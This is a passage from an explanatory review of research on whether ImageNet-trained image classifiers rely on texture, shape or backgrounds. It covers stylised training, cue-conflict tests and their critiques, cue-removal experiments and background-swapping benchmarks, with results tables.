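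The method used for the cue-conflict images would have been far too slow for more than a million photographs. The team used a faster one from *Arbitrary Style Transfer in Real-time with Adaptive Instance Normalization* (Huang and Belongie, 2017), which gives the photograph's features the same mean and variance as the painting's. Using two methods also meant that a network could not do well on the cue-conflict test just by learning the artifacts of one of them.

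To check that local evidence no longer sufficed, the team trained and tested BagNets on the new images. The table gives top-5 accuracy, with the training images named before the arrow and the test images after it:

| Network | ImageNet → ImageNet | ImageNet → stylised | Stylised → stylised | Stylised → ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 16.4% | 79.0% | 82.6% |
| BagNet, 33 pixels | 86.4% | 4.2% | 48.9% | 53.0% |
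| BagNet, 17 pixels | 80.3% | 2.5% | 29.3% | 32.6% |
| BagNet, 9 pixels | 70.0% | 1.4% | 10.0% | 10.9% |

A network limited to 9-pixel patches reaches 70.0% accuracy on ordinary photographs but 10.0% on stylised ones, even when it is trained on stylised images. ResNet-50, which can combine distant parts of an image, loses much less accuracy.

ResNet-50 also transfers well in only one direction. After training on ordinary photographs it fails on most stylised ones, but after training on stylised images it still scores 82.6% on ordinary photographs. Its initial weights came from ImageNet training, so part of that 82.6% could be left over from that earlier training. Probably not much is, because the BagNets also started with ImageNet weights, and the 9-pixel version's score on ordinary photographs fell from 70.0% to 10.9% after training on stylised images.

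Stylised training raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%, so a CNN's texture bias depends heavily on its training images and is not fixed by its design. *Transferring Styles for Reduced Texture Bias and Improved Robustness in Semantic Segmentation* (2025) reports that the technique also raised a measure of shape bias by more than 30 points in a CNN that labels every pixel of a street scene.

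Geirhos and colleagues then compared four ways of training the same network. The detection score comes from Pascal VOC, where a model must find objects and draw boxes around them. The corruption score comes from ImageNet-C, which damages ImageNet's test images in 15 ways, including noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression.

| Training images | Top-1 | Top-5 | Detection (higher is better) | Corruption error (lower is better) |
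|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.13% | 92.86% | 70.7 | 76.7 |
| Stylised | 60.18% | 82.62% | 70.6 | 77.3 |
| Both | 74.59% | 92.14% | 74.0 | 69.3 |
| Both, then ImageNet | 76.72% | 93.28% | 75.1 | 73.8 |

The researchers conclude that a shape-based representation improves detection and robustness, and even accuracy on ImageNet if the network has a final round of training on ordinary photographs. The table supports the narrower claim that the gains came from mixing stylised and ordinary images. The network trained only on stylised images had a shape bias of 81%, but it did no better than the standard network at detection or on ImageNet-C. The network with the best accuracy had also trained for longer and on twice as many images. The comparison includes no network with the same amount of extra training on ordinary photographs, so its lead of 0.6 points in top-1 accuracy may have nothing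 to do with shape.

Results on a separate set of distortions support the researchers' view more strongly. The researchers added noise to photographs, lowered the contrast, and removed coarse or fine detail, in steps of increasing strength. The network trained only on stylised images did better than the standard one on almost all of these distortions and often came close to human accuracy, though it had seen none of them in training. This was surprising because earlier work had found that training on one distortion generally does not help with others.

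Blur was the exception, and the researchers suggest this is because paintings contain a lot of fine detail and the network had come to depend on sharp edges. The same weakness appears on ImageNet-C, where stylised training lowered the error for Gaussian noise from 79.8 to 71.2 but raised it for defocus blur from 74.7 to 88.8. It also raised the error for changes in brightness from 56.6 to 79.0, although brightening a picture does not change the shapes in it.

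### Does shape cause the robustness?

Stylised training makes texture useless as a cue, which pushes the network towards shape, but it also exposes the network to a much wider range of colours and surfaces. Either change could explain why the network performs better on corrupted images. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) separated the two by raising shape bias in another way, in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*.

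They used edge maps, which are black-and-white line drawings that a program traces from photographs. An edge map keeps the outlines and removes the texture but adds no variety of style. Most of their experiments used a small ResNet-18 and 20 ImageNet classes. The networks trained first on one kind of altered image and then on a mixture of altered and ordinary ones, and all of them scored about 87% on undamaged photographs. The researchers tested them on 100 cue-conflict images and on the 15 kinds of damage in ImageNet-C. The shape bias in this table comes from applying the formula above to their counts:

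| Altered training images | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | Accuracy on damaged images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary photographs only) | 11 | 39 | 22% | 64.7% |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 94% | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75% | 62.0% |
| Stylised edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90% | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then stylised photographs | 62 | 5 | 93% | 71.6% |
| Stylised edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 63% | 79.0% |

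Training on edge maps led to four times as many shape answers as training on ordinary photographs, but slightly lower accuracy on damaged images. Training on a blend of stylised edge maps and photographs gave the highest accuracy on those images, yet produced relatively few shape answers. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that the variety of styles causes the robustness and that the higher shape bias is a by-product. Styles taken from other ImageNet photographs worked nearly as well as styles taken from paintings.

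Mummadi and colleagues' claim that training with edge maps produces more shape bias than training with stylised photographs depends on the measure. They count shape answers, and the network trained with edge maps gave more (46) than the one trained with stylised photographs (34). The formula of Geirhos and colleagues reverses the order, giving 75% for edge maps and 94% for stylised photographs, because the network trained with stylised photographs almost never answered with the texture. A test without texture conflicts supports Mummadi and colleagues. When they cut photographs into a 4 × 4 grid and shuffled the pieces, accuracy fell to 28% for the network trained with edge maps and 36% for the one trained with stylised photographs, so the edge-map network depended more on how the parts were arranged.

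Their main conclusion holds on either measure. Training on edge maps raised shape bias from 22% to 75% but did not improve robustness, and the most robust network had a shape bias of only 63%. The researchers repeated parts of the study with 200 classes and with several other networks, including ResNet-50. Each time, networks trained on edge maps and then on stylised photographs gave more shape answers than those trained on stylised photographs alone, but were less accurate on damaged images.

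These results show that a stronger shape bias is not enough to make a network robust, but they do not rule out that shape helps a little. Edge maps look very different from photographs, and training on them may do harm that hides a benefit.

A final experiment in the same paper bears on why networks prefer texture. The researchers retrained only the scales and offsets in a network's normalisation layers, which rescale the responses of its filters, and left the filters unchanged. After retraining on stylised images, a network previously trained only on ordinary photographs gave 130 shape answers on 400 cue-conflict images, up from 63. After retraining on blurred images, its accuracy on blurred photographs rose from 43.0% to 77.3%. Since the filters had not changed, the network must already have been computing features that respond to shape and features that survive blur, but giving them little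 weight. Baker and colleagues had concluded that such networks do not appear to represent an object's overall shape at all. The retraining result does not settle whether they do, because a network can give a shape answer by recognising a few parts of an object's outline.

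## Whether ImageNet models really depend on texture

A network can prefer texture when texture and shape conflict without depending on texture in ordinary photographs. The cue-conflict test measures preference, meaning which cue decides the answer when two cues point to different classes. But people often cite it as evidence of reliance, which is how much accuracy a network loses when one cue is weakened and the others are left in place.

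In the invented network from the previous section, texture adds 4 to a logit and shape adds 3. If the best rival class has a logit of 2 for an ordinary photograph of a cat, removing the fur texture leaves the cat class with a logit of 3, which is still the highest, so the network doesn't rely on texture for this picture. If the rival's logit is 3.5, removing the fur texture causes an error. In both cases, texture would still outweigh shape if the two indicated different classes.

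### Why networks come to prefer texture

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, first tested whether shape is harder than texture for CNNs to learn. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on images whose shape and texture conflicted, labeled by shape for some networks and by texture for others. Their cleanest comparison used Navon figures, which are large letters built from small copies of another letter, so that either letter is equally recoverable in principle. Both networks learned to identify the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, and AlexNet needed less data and time to learn the large one. The preference for texture therefore seems to come from training on ImageNet rather than from the design of CNNs.

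One cause of the texture bias is random cropping, a routine step in that training. For each training image, the program cuts out a random rectangle covering 8% to 100% of the picture and enlarges it to full size. This adds variety, but a crop from the middle of a cat contains fur and no outline. When the researchers used central crops instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%, while its top-1 accuracy fell from 76.6% to 70.7%. Shape bias also rose in the three other networks they tried.

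They also distorted the colours of training images, blurred them and added noise, all of which make fine surface detail less dependable. In this table each row keeps the changes from the rows above it:

| Change to ResNet-50's training | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | ImageNet top-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.7% | 48.4% | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| Colour distortion | 15.3% | 44.2% | 25.8% | 76.9% |
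| Blur | 17.2% | 38.8% | 30.7% | 76.8% |
| Noise | 20.1% | 35.5% | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the image | 29.1% | 30.7% | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| Distortions on more of the images | 33.3% | 27.1% | 55.2% | 72.0% |
| Three times as much training | 38.3% | 23.3% | 62.2% | 71.1% |

Shape answers more than tripled, so the higher shape bias isn't just the result of the network getting worse at texture. Accuracy on hand-drawn sketches of ImageNet's classes also rose from 22.4% to 30.5%, but accuracy on ImageNet itself fell by 5.5 points.

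The training objective mattered less. SimCLR trains a network without class labels to match differently altered copies of the same image. It gave a shape bias of 37.0%, compared with 21.9% for ordinary training, but ordinary training with the same alterations reached 40.4%, so the alterations probably explain the gain. The network's design had a small effect too. Replacing the convolutions in a ResNet-50 with a local form of attention, the operation used in transformers, gave a shape bias of 20.2%, against 23.2% for the comparison network. Three networks designed to resemble the primate visual system scored between 14.9% and 36.7%.

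Hermann and colleagues then tested whether networks that prefer texture still contain information about shape. They froze an ImageNet-trained AlexNet and trained simple classifiers on the output of its last convolutional layer. The classifiers correctly identified the shape in 77.9% of cue-conflict images and the texture in 65.6%, compared with 6.25% for random guessing. For ResNet-50, the figures were 66.2% and 80.9%. In both networks, later layers contained less information about shape. These findings agree with the retraining result of Mummadi and colleagues but, like that result, don't show whether the networks represent whole outlines.

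### Objections to the cue-conflict test

Style transfer repaints the whole picture. A cat with an elephant's skin also has elephant skin behind it, so a CNN can collect evidence for "elephant" everywhere but evidence for "cat" only where the cat is. Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, measured how much this matters. They kept one ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 and edited only the test images:

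| Test images | Shape bias | Answers matching either cue |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.4% | 65.8% |
| Landscape behind the object | 55.2% | 58.8% |
| White behind the object | 66.3% | 66.3% |
| White, object at half size | 87.7% | 57.1% |

Halving an object's width and height leaves a quarter of its textured surface but half the length of its outline, so the researchers expected networks to rely more on shape when objects were smaller. The same network can therefore appear strongly texture-biased or strongly shape-biased, depending on how much of each cue the picture contains. The white background also makes the outline stand out more than it would in a photograph, so the nearly even result with a landscape background may be more realistic.

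Wolff and Wolff trained a ResNet-18 on simple artificial images, each combining two features, such as a coloured circle and a striped patch. When the features conflicted, the model tended to rely on the one that covered more pixels, whether it was a colour, a shape or a texture.

Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, took their method from studies of how children learn words. They compared a cue-conflict image with two others, one that shared its shape and one that shared its texture, and recorded which had the more similar feature vector. With the original images, an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 matched by shape only 2% of the time. As the researchers faded the background to white, every network they tested matched by shape more often. A vision transformer and CLIP reached 70% to 80%, but the ResNet-50 ended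 only slightly above half.

An untrained ResNet-50 also chose the shape match most of the time, so that choice alone doesn't show that a network understands shape. Two images with the same outline in the same place share many pixels, and a network can treat them as similar for that reason. The researchers therefore moved the objects to random positions. All the networks still chose shape more often than texture, though results varied more. With unfamiliar shapes and textures, the preference for shape was weaker, and some networks preferred texture when the objects were large.

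Background texture may also distort comparisons between training methods. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing this texture from the test images raised the shape bias of ordinary networks about as much as training on stylised images raised shape bias on the original test images.

The repainted backgrounds help to explain why the networks' scores were so low, but people saw the same backgrounds and still answered with the shape about 96% of the time.

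Another objection is that the "textures" contain more than texture. The style transfer also carries over colours. For man-made objects, Geirhos and colleagues used pictures of many objects side by side, and pieces of those objects survive the transfer. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, by Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, shows an image of a boat made with the texture of chairs. Parts of chairs remain visible in it, so a network that answers "chair" may have recognised a chair leg.

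In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues tested for this leakage by comparing how well networks recognised each class from cue-conflict images, plain silhouettes and edge drawings. Recognition from the supposed textures was partly correlated with recognition from the silhouettes and edge drawings, which show only shape. Recognition from the supposed shapes was correlated with recognition from the edge drawings but not from the silhouettes, so the cue-conflict images may contain little information about an object's overall outline.

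The human results also have problems. Participants answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of objects, which could have nudged them towards shape when they recognised both cues. The textures were also hard to identify. When Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both cues in cue-conflict images, the participants got 78% of the shapes right but only 42% of the textures. They also agreed less about textures, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.29 compared with 0.73 for shapes, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. People may have preferred shape partly because they couldn't tell what the texture was.

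### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues avoided conflicts altogether. They took photographs of objects in the 16 categories of the original study, weakened one cue at a time, and measured

relative accuracy = accuracy on altered images / accuracy on original images

A value of 1 means the change made no difference. They weakened shape by cutting each image into a grid and shuffling the pieces. A 3 × 3 grid breaks up the overall outline, or global shape, and a 6 × 6 grid also breaks up parts such as a beak or a handle, which they call local shape. They weakened texture with a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour. This smooths fur and gravel but mostly keeps strong edges. They removed colour by converting the images to greyscale.

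The test set had 50 images for each category. Each of the 20 participants saw only one version of any image, with the same timing as in the original experiment. They then either clicked "not clear" or chose from an alphabetical grid of 16 words, which removed the problem with the icons. A network was counted as correct only if it gave the right category a total probability above 0.5.

| | Without global shape | Without local shape | With weakened texture | Without colour |
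|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.965 | 0.763 | 0.979 | 0.999 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 0.832 | 0.276 | 0.795 | 0.924 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 0.943 | 0.618 | 0.867 | 0.948 |
| ConvNeXt V2 (a newer CNN) | 0.949 | 0.647 | 0.925 | 0.969 |
| EfficientNet | 0.870 | 0.240 | 0.892 | 0.987 |
| Vision transformer | 0.930 | 0.636 | 0.921 | 0.977 |
| DeiT (a vision transformer) | 0.938 | 0.730 | 0.926 | 0.969 |
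| CLIP | 0.959 | 0.758 | 0.949 | 0.984 |

The standard ResNet-50 kept about 80% of its accuracy after texture filtering and 28% after fine shuffling. The researchers conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape and are not inherently biased towards texture. On their account, the texture bias reported in the original experiment may have been this reliance on local shape.

The two ResNet-50s have the same design, so the rise from 0.276 to 0.618 must come from training. The modern recipe trains for longer and alters the training images more heavily. Some of those alterations, such as pasting a rectangle from one image into another, resemble patch shuffling, so part of the gain may come from familiarity with images that look cut up. Modern training also doesn't guarantee a better score, since EfficientNet did slightly worse than the standard ResNet-50 on images without local shape.

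Burgert and colleagues repeated the test on all 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1k, adjusting the measure so that random guessing scores 0. Average relative accuracy was 0.62 with weakened texture and 0.24 without local shape, and accuracy depended more on local shape than on texture for 88% of classes. The exceptions include corn, zebras, spider's webs, guacamole and stone walls, most of which have a distinctive pattern that remains after shuffling.

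### Whether the two losses are comparable

The comparison between 0.276 and 0.795 assumes that the shuffling and the filter remove similar amounts of what they target. The researchers' own measurements show otherwise. They scored how much texture remained from local contrast and fine detail, and how much shape remained from the edges:

| Change | Texture remaining | Shape remaining |
|---|---|---|
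| Bilateral filter | 0.521 | 0.796 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.349 | 0.662 |
| 6 × 6 shuffling | 1.000 | 0.176 |

The filter removes about 48% of the texture, while shuffling removes about 82% of the shape. One could try to correct for this difference by dividing each loss of accuracy by the fraction of the cue removed. ResNet-50 lost 0.205 with the filter and 0.724 with shuffling, which gives 0.43 for texture and 0.88 for shape. Local shape would still have the larger effect, but the calculation assumes that accuracy falls linearly as a cue is removed. A network may do well with half of a texture and fail completely once the rest is removed.

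Shuffling also damages texture more than its perfect score suggests. The measures are based on small-scale contrast and the score is capped at 1, so the extra edges between pieces don't affect it. In a control experiment, the researchers drew the seams of a shuffled image onto the original without moving anything. With an 8 × 8 grid, the seams alone cut the standard ResNet-50's relative accuracy to 0.540, while full shuffling cut it to 0.069. Most of the damage therefore comes from moving the pieces, but the seams cause a large part of it.

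The drop in accuracy on shuffled images is also hard to attribute to lost shape alone, because shuffling breaks up local patches too. Each piece of a 6 × 6 grid is about 37 pixels wide. A 33-pixel patch, the largest size in Brendel and Bethge's BagNets, fits inside a piece at only 25 of 1,369 possible positions, or about 2%, so after shuffling nearly every patch has a seam through it. A network that added up local patches without using an object's outline could therefore also do very badly on this test. Much of the disagreement may be about whether to call a flamingo's beak or a patch of scales "local shape" or "texture".

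Another weakness is that the team mostly picked photographs that a ResNet-50 classified most confidently. When a model is confident, it can lose some evidence and still answer correctly, as in the example with a rival logit of 2, so this choice probably makes a ResNet-50 look less reliant on each cue than it is. The test on all 1,000 classes avoids that selection, and there the loss from weakened texture was nearly twice as large (38% instead of 20.5%). However, that test also requires finer distinctions, such as those between dog breeds, which could also explain the difference.

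Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to equalise the damage by measuring how well the categories could still be told apart after each change and comparing changes with similar losses. With blur for texture and a grid distortion for shape, the result reversed, and reliance on texture came out stronger than reliance on shape. This shows that the ranking depends on the method used to remove each cue and the amount removed. It doesn't prove the earlier study's ranking wrong, because that study used a filter and shuffling instead.

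The comparison between people and networks is much safer, because both saw the same altered images. The standard ResNet-50 lost about 20% of its accuracy when the texture was filtered, while people lost about 2%. With fine shuffling, the network lost 72% and people lost 24%. The network depended more than people did on both cues.

### Scoring shape and texture separately

Shape bias is a ratio, so it can hide how well a network recognises either cue. In an example from *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, a network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right has the same 80% shape bias as one that gets 80% of shapes and 20% of textures right. The score can also rise only because a network gets worse at textures.

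The original test also restricts answers to 16 categories. If a network's first choice is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", excluding rabbits makes its answer "cat". This restriction raised the average share of correct shape answers across ImageNet-trained CNNs from 4% to 20%, and of texture answers from 21% to 30%.

Kim and colleagues built a replacement called REFINED-BIAS, which presents shape and texture separately. It has ten classes with distinctive shapes, such as hourglasses, and ten with distinctive surfaces, such as strawberries and cheetahs, with 300 source photographs for each. To make the shape images, a program finds the object, blurs its surface and draws the remaining contours in white on black. To make the texture images, it cuts patches from inside the object and rearranges them. People named 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures correctly.

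The score uses the position of the correct class in the network's full ranking of classes. If rᵢ is that position for image i, then over N images

sensitivity = (1/N) Σᵢ 1/rᵢ

A correct first choice counts as 1, a second place as 1/2 and a hundredth place as 1/100. Three images with the correct class in first, second and fourth place would give (1 + 0.5 + 0.25)/3, or 0.58. Each network gets one score for shape and another for texture:

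| Network | Shape bias on cue-conflict images | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 9 pixels | 6.5% | 0.05 | 0.72 |
| VGG-16 | 11.3% | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| ResNet-50, standard | 22.2% | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 20.5% | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| ResNet-50, stylised and ordinary images | 36.6% | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| ResNet-50, strong adversarial training | 73.8% | 0.43 | 0.50 |
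| CMT-B (part CNN, part transformer) | 29.9% | 0.89 | 0.62 |

The standard ResNet-50 recognises shape and texture about equally well, although it classifies by texture in most cases where the two conflict. Modern training makes it much better at recognising shape and somewhat better at recognising texture, but hardly changes its cue-conflict score. This is the clearest sign in either study that the usual score can fail to reflect a large change in how well a network recognises shape.

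Adversarial training uses images with small changes designed to fool the network. A network trained this way has a shape bias of 73.8%, which looks far more human than the standard network's 22.2%, but it recognises both shape and texture less well. Lowering the numerical precision of a network's weights also raises its shape bias while reducing its sensitivity to both cues.

REFINED-BIAS contains no images in which shape and texture conflict, so its "shape preference", which is shape sensitivity divided by the sum of shape and texture sensitivity, doesn't show which cue a model would follow if they did. It also doesn't remove anything from ordinary photographs, so it measures how well a model can use a cue, not how much the model relies on it. The near tie for ResNet-50 depends on which classes the team chose, because strawberries could be easier to recognise from their surface than hourglasses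 from their outline. When the team tried less distinctive classes, the differences between training methods mostly disappeared.

The researchers validated the test partly by checking that methods meant to promote shape raised the shape preference it measured, as they had expected. This check is reasonable, but it would count against a test that correctly found one of those methods ineffective. The separate scores are more useful than the claim to have found the true preference.

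### Shape bias and performance on other images

Geirhos and colleagues had hoped that more shape bias would make networks more robust, but Mummadi and colleagues found that it didn't help with corrupted images. In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) used a wider range of tests to compare 48 versions of ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet-1k without outside data but by different methods. Because the models shared an architecture, architectural differences could not explain any correlations between bias and generalization.

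Networks with a stronger, more human-like shape bias were less accurate on ImageNet and on newer or relabelled versions of its test set. On cartoons, sketches and other unusual depictions, shape bias helped moderately among networks without adversarial training. Among adversarially trained networks, performance on such pictures and against adversarial attacks peaked at a shape bias of about 50%. Shape bias did not predict performance across all the tests.

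Other studies seem to disagree about whether more accurate models have more shape bias. Hermann and colleagues found that they did among 16 network designs trained in the same way. Kim and colleagues reproduced both trends with cue-conflict images. More accurate networks had less shape bias when they varied the training of a ResNet-50, but more when they varied the design. They also scored sensitivity to shape and texture separately, which explains much of the ResNet-50 result, because the more accurate versions were more sensitive to both. Shape bias is a ratio, so it can fall even as a network gets better at using both cues, if its sensitivity to texture improves faster or if it classifies more of the conflicting images by texture.

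Across CNN designs, there was more of a trade-off. Networks whose features could each draw on a larger area of the image were more sensitive to shape and less sensitive to texture. The 9-pixel BagNet fits this pattern as an extreme case, since each of its features covers almost nothing of an outline. The designs also differ in depth and in other ways, so this is only a correlation.

### Larger models and models trained with text

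Burgert and colleagues found that CLIP came closest to people in their experiment, and suggest that learning from captions favours what an object is over its surface details. The evidence for that explanation is modest, because DeiT, a transformer of the same size trained only on ImageNet-1k's labels, did almost as well. Most of CLIP's lead over the standard ResNet-50 is therefore possible without captions.

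A more direct test is to add language to the training of an otherwise ordinary classifier. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that this made networks favour shape over texture much more on cue-conflict images made from TinyImageNet, a reduced version of the dataset. Such images test which cue a network prefers, so the result does not show whether the networks also rely less on texture.

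More training data doesn't always increase shape bias. Earlier studies found more shape bias in models pretrained on more data, but Gavrikov and Keuper point to a ResNet-50 trained on about 100 million additional unlabeled images. It performed better overall than the ordinary ResNet-50, although both had a shape bias of 0.21.

In the newest comparison, Kim and colleagues added a simple ImageNet classifier to six vision transformers. Three were from OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, and three were from DINOv2, which learned from 142 million images without captions. All six were significantly better with shape than with texture on REFINED-BIAS, but two of the three OpenCLIP models showed no significant preference on cue-conflict images. DINOv2's result is further evidence that a network can become good at shape without text.

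### Claims that hold under both methods

Both methods show that ImageNet-trained CNNs use shape. Simple classifiers can read shape from their hidden layers, the models follow shape over texture in most conflicts once the background is white, and scrambling shape greatly lowers their accuracy. Texture matters to them too. Even when a filter left half of the texture, a standard ResNet-50 lost about ten times as large a share of its accuracy as people did.

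Both methods also show that a CNN's architecture does not determine how it uses these cues. Changing only the training images shifted a ResNet-50 from answering mostly by texture to answering mostly by shape, and a modern training recipe more than doubled the same architecture's performance on images without local shape. A result from a 2018 ResNet-50 is therefore poor evidence about a current model, even one with the same architecture.

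Researchers have not settled whether a standard ResNet-50 relies more on texture or on shape in ordinary photographs. The answer depends on how they remove each cue, and a fair comparison would need an agreed boundary between a small piece of shape and a large piece of texture.

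## What models take from image backgrounds

In the average class of ImageNet-1k the object fills only about a third of the picture, and shape and texture are mostly properties of that third. The rest of the picture can matter in three ways. It can contain information about the class, a model can use that information, and a model can need it to get the answer right. Each of these requires its own evidence. If a network can learn to classify photographs with the object removed, the information is there, but an ordinary network may still ignore it. And a network may draw on the background of a photograph that it would have classified correctly anyway. (Whether using the background is a fault depends on the purpose, as it does with hummingbird feeders.)

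### Photographs with the object removed

Zhu, Xie and Yuille (2016), in *Object Recognition with and without Objects*, blacked out the boxes that people had drawn around the objects in ImageNet-1k and trained AlexNet on what remained. They trained a second AlexNet on the contents of the boxes and a third on whole photographs, then tested each network on all three kinds of picture. These are the top-1 accuracies on the 50,000 validation images:

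| Trained on | Whole photographs | Objects only | Backgrounds only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole photographs | 58.2% | 50.7% | 3.8% |
| Objects only | 33.4% | 60.8% | 1.4% |
| Backgrounds only | 4.3% | 1.7% | 14.4% |

Random guessing would score 0.1%, so 14.4% without the object means that backgrounds contain a good deal of information about the class. The ordinary network got only 3.8% of the same pictures right, but its training images contained nothing like a large black rectangle, so this score is not a good measure of how much it uses the background of a whole photograph. The rectangle also shows the size and proportions of the missing object, which may account for part of the 14.4%.

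The network trained only on objects scored 27 points lower when the backgrounds were restored, so removing backgrounds from training did not stop them from affecting its predictions.

Zhu and colleagues also compared AlexNet with people, after merging the 1,000 classes into 127 broader ones. People did better on objects alone (81.3% against 75.3%) and much worse on backgrounds alone (18.4% against 41.7%). The background comparison favors the network, because it had trained on 289,031 photographs with the objects blacked out, while the volunteers knew the classes but had not practiced on such images.

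Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, built a more careful set of tests called ImageNet-9. It groups 370 ImageNet-1k classes into nine broad ones: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. Each group has 5,045 training images and 450 test images. The researchers made seven altered versions of every picture, using either the boxes or GrabCut, a program that traces an object's outline:

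| Version | Object | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Only-BG-B | black rectangle | unchanged |
| Only-BG-T | covered with copies of a strip of the background | unchanged |
| No-FG | black silhouette | unchanged |
| Only-FG | unchanged | black |
| Mixed-Same | unchanged | from another picture of the same group |
| Mixed-Rand | unchanged | from a picture of a random group |
| Mixed-Next | unchanged | from a picture of the next group in a fixed order |

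ResNet-50 networks, each trained on one of the three versions of the images without objects, scored between 42% and 49% on ordinary test photographs, where guessing would give 11%. Their scores on background-only test images were in a similar range or higher, reaching 71% for the network trained and tested on silhouettes, which still show the object's outline.

Some of this accuracy comes from the size of the hole. A network trained on objects against black, with no scenery to learn from, still scored about 23% on the background-only images. The networks trained on backgrounds scored far higher, so the scenery itself must be informative.

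### Swapping one background for another

To find out whether an ordinary network uses this information, Xiao and colleagues kept the object and changed what was behind it. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1k scored 96.2% on the original photographs, 82.3% with a background from the same group and 76.3% with a background from a random group. The background gap is the difference between the last two figures:

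82.3 − 76.3 = 6.0 percentage points

Comparing random backgrounds with the original photographs would have given a gap of 19.9 points, more than three times as large, but 13.9 of those points are also lost when the new background comes from the right group. Cutting and pasting leaves rough edges and traces of the old scene, which can lower a network's accuracy whatever the new background shows. Both kinds of swapped picture have these flaws, so subtracting one score from the other removes most of their effect. This subtraction is the main answer to the objection that pasted pictures are unnatural, and the earlier experiment with black rectangles had no similar control.

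The background gap measures only how much a network uses backgrounds to tell the nine broad groups apart. A hummingbird pasted onto the plain from an ostrich photo counts as having a same-group background, even though the feeder in its original photo is gone. If the network mistakes the hummingbird for another kind of bird, the answer still counts as correct. A network could therefore rely heavily on feeders to identify hummingbirds, or on a dog breed's usual surroundings to identify the breed, with almost no effect on its background gap.

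Across five networks trained on ImageNet-1k, the gap ranged from 6.0 to 13.6 points. Networks trained only on the nine groups had larger gaps, from 12.6 to 22.0 points. ResNet-50 had a gap of 14.3 points after training on all the ImageNet photographs of those groups, more than twice its gap after training on the full dataset.

Xiao and colleagues tried to explain the gap. Training with finer classes reduced it by only 2.3 points, adding more images from the same groups barely changed it, and adversarial training did not help. They suggest that images from the rest of ImageNet might be responsible. Some of the remaining classes are scenery, such as "seashore" and "valley", and learning them could help a network separate a scene from the animal in it. The study doesn't test this.

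### How often the background is necessary

The same paper reports that networks need the background to classify about 35% of photographs correctly. The researchers counted the pictures that a ResNet-50 classified correctly in their original form but got wrong when the object was on a random background. The network had trained on the smaller version of ImageNet-9, which has about 45,000 images.

The full results make it possible to check that figure. All four networks in this table are ResNet-50s. The first three trained on the smaller set, either as it was or with swapped backgrounds, and the last on about four times as many original photographs:

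| Test images | Originals | Same-group backgrounds | Random backgrounds | More originals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 86.0% | 75.0% | 73.2% | 96.3% |
| Same-group background | 73.8% | 74.4% | 71.3% | 89.9% |
| Black background | 63.2% | 61.7% | 74.9% | 84.1% |
| Random background | 53.6% | 51.4% | 71.5% | 75.6% |
| Next group's background | 48.8% | 45.4% | 71.1% | 71.2% |
| Background alone (Only-BG-T) | 40.5% | 41.6% | 14.6% | 43.6% |

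The first network's accuracy fell by 32 points when random backgrounds replaced the original ones. About 12 of those points were already lost with a background from the same group, so they come from the pasting or from the loss of the particular scene. The other 20 points, about a fifth of the photographs, depend on which group the background comes from. The corresponding figure for the ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet-1k is the 6.0 points above, so the 35% is a poor estimate for standard ImageNet models.

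A random background also does two things at once: it takes away helpful evidence and adds misleading evidence. The black backgrounds separate these to some extent. For the network trained on more originals, going from a same-group background to black cost 5.8 points, and going from black to a random background cost another 8.5. It often recognised the object with no background at all and then failed when there was a wrong one. (Black backgrounds are unusual too, so the split is rough.)

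### The most misleading backgrounds

Xiao and colleagues also searched for the worst background for each object. For 87.5% of the objects, they found at least one that made the network classify the image as the background's group. This figure is not a failure rate, because it depends on how many backgrounds are tried. If there were 3,600 backgrounds, and each had an independent 1 in 1,700 chance of misleading the network about a particular object, 88% of objects would have at least one background that works, although a randomly chosen one would almost never do so.

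Some real backgrounds mislead networks much more than others. The most misleading insect background caused a network to classify 52% of non-insect objects as insects, while most insect backgrounds did so far less often. A network's average score on random backgrounds therefore combines results from many harmless backgrounds and a few that are very strong cues.

*Corner Cases* (2025) uses this variation to build a harder test. It takes backgrounds from ten classes with strong background cues, including "snorkel", "bobsled" and "volleyball", instead of drawing them at random. The objects come from nine dog breeds and the box turtle, which models recognise mainly by the animal itself.

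### Training on random backgrounds

If backgrounds don't predict the label during training, learning them doesn't help a network classify the training images. Consistent with this, the ResNet-50 trained on random backgrounds scored 14.6% on backgrounds alone, not far above chance, and between 71% and 75% on every test that included the object. It was 22 points more accurate than the network trained on the same number of original photographs when objects were placed on the next group's backgrounds.

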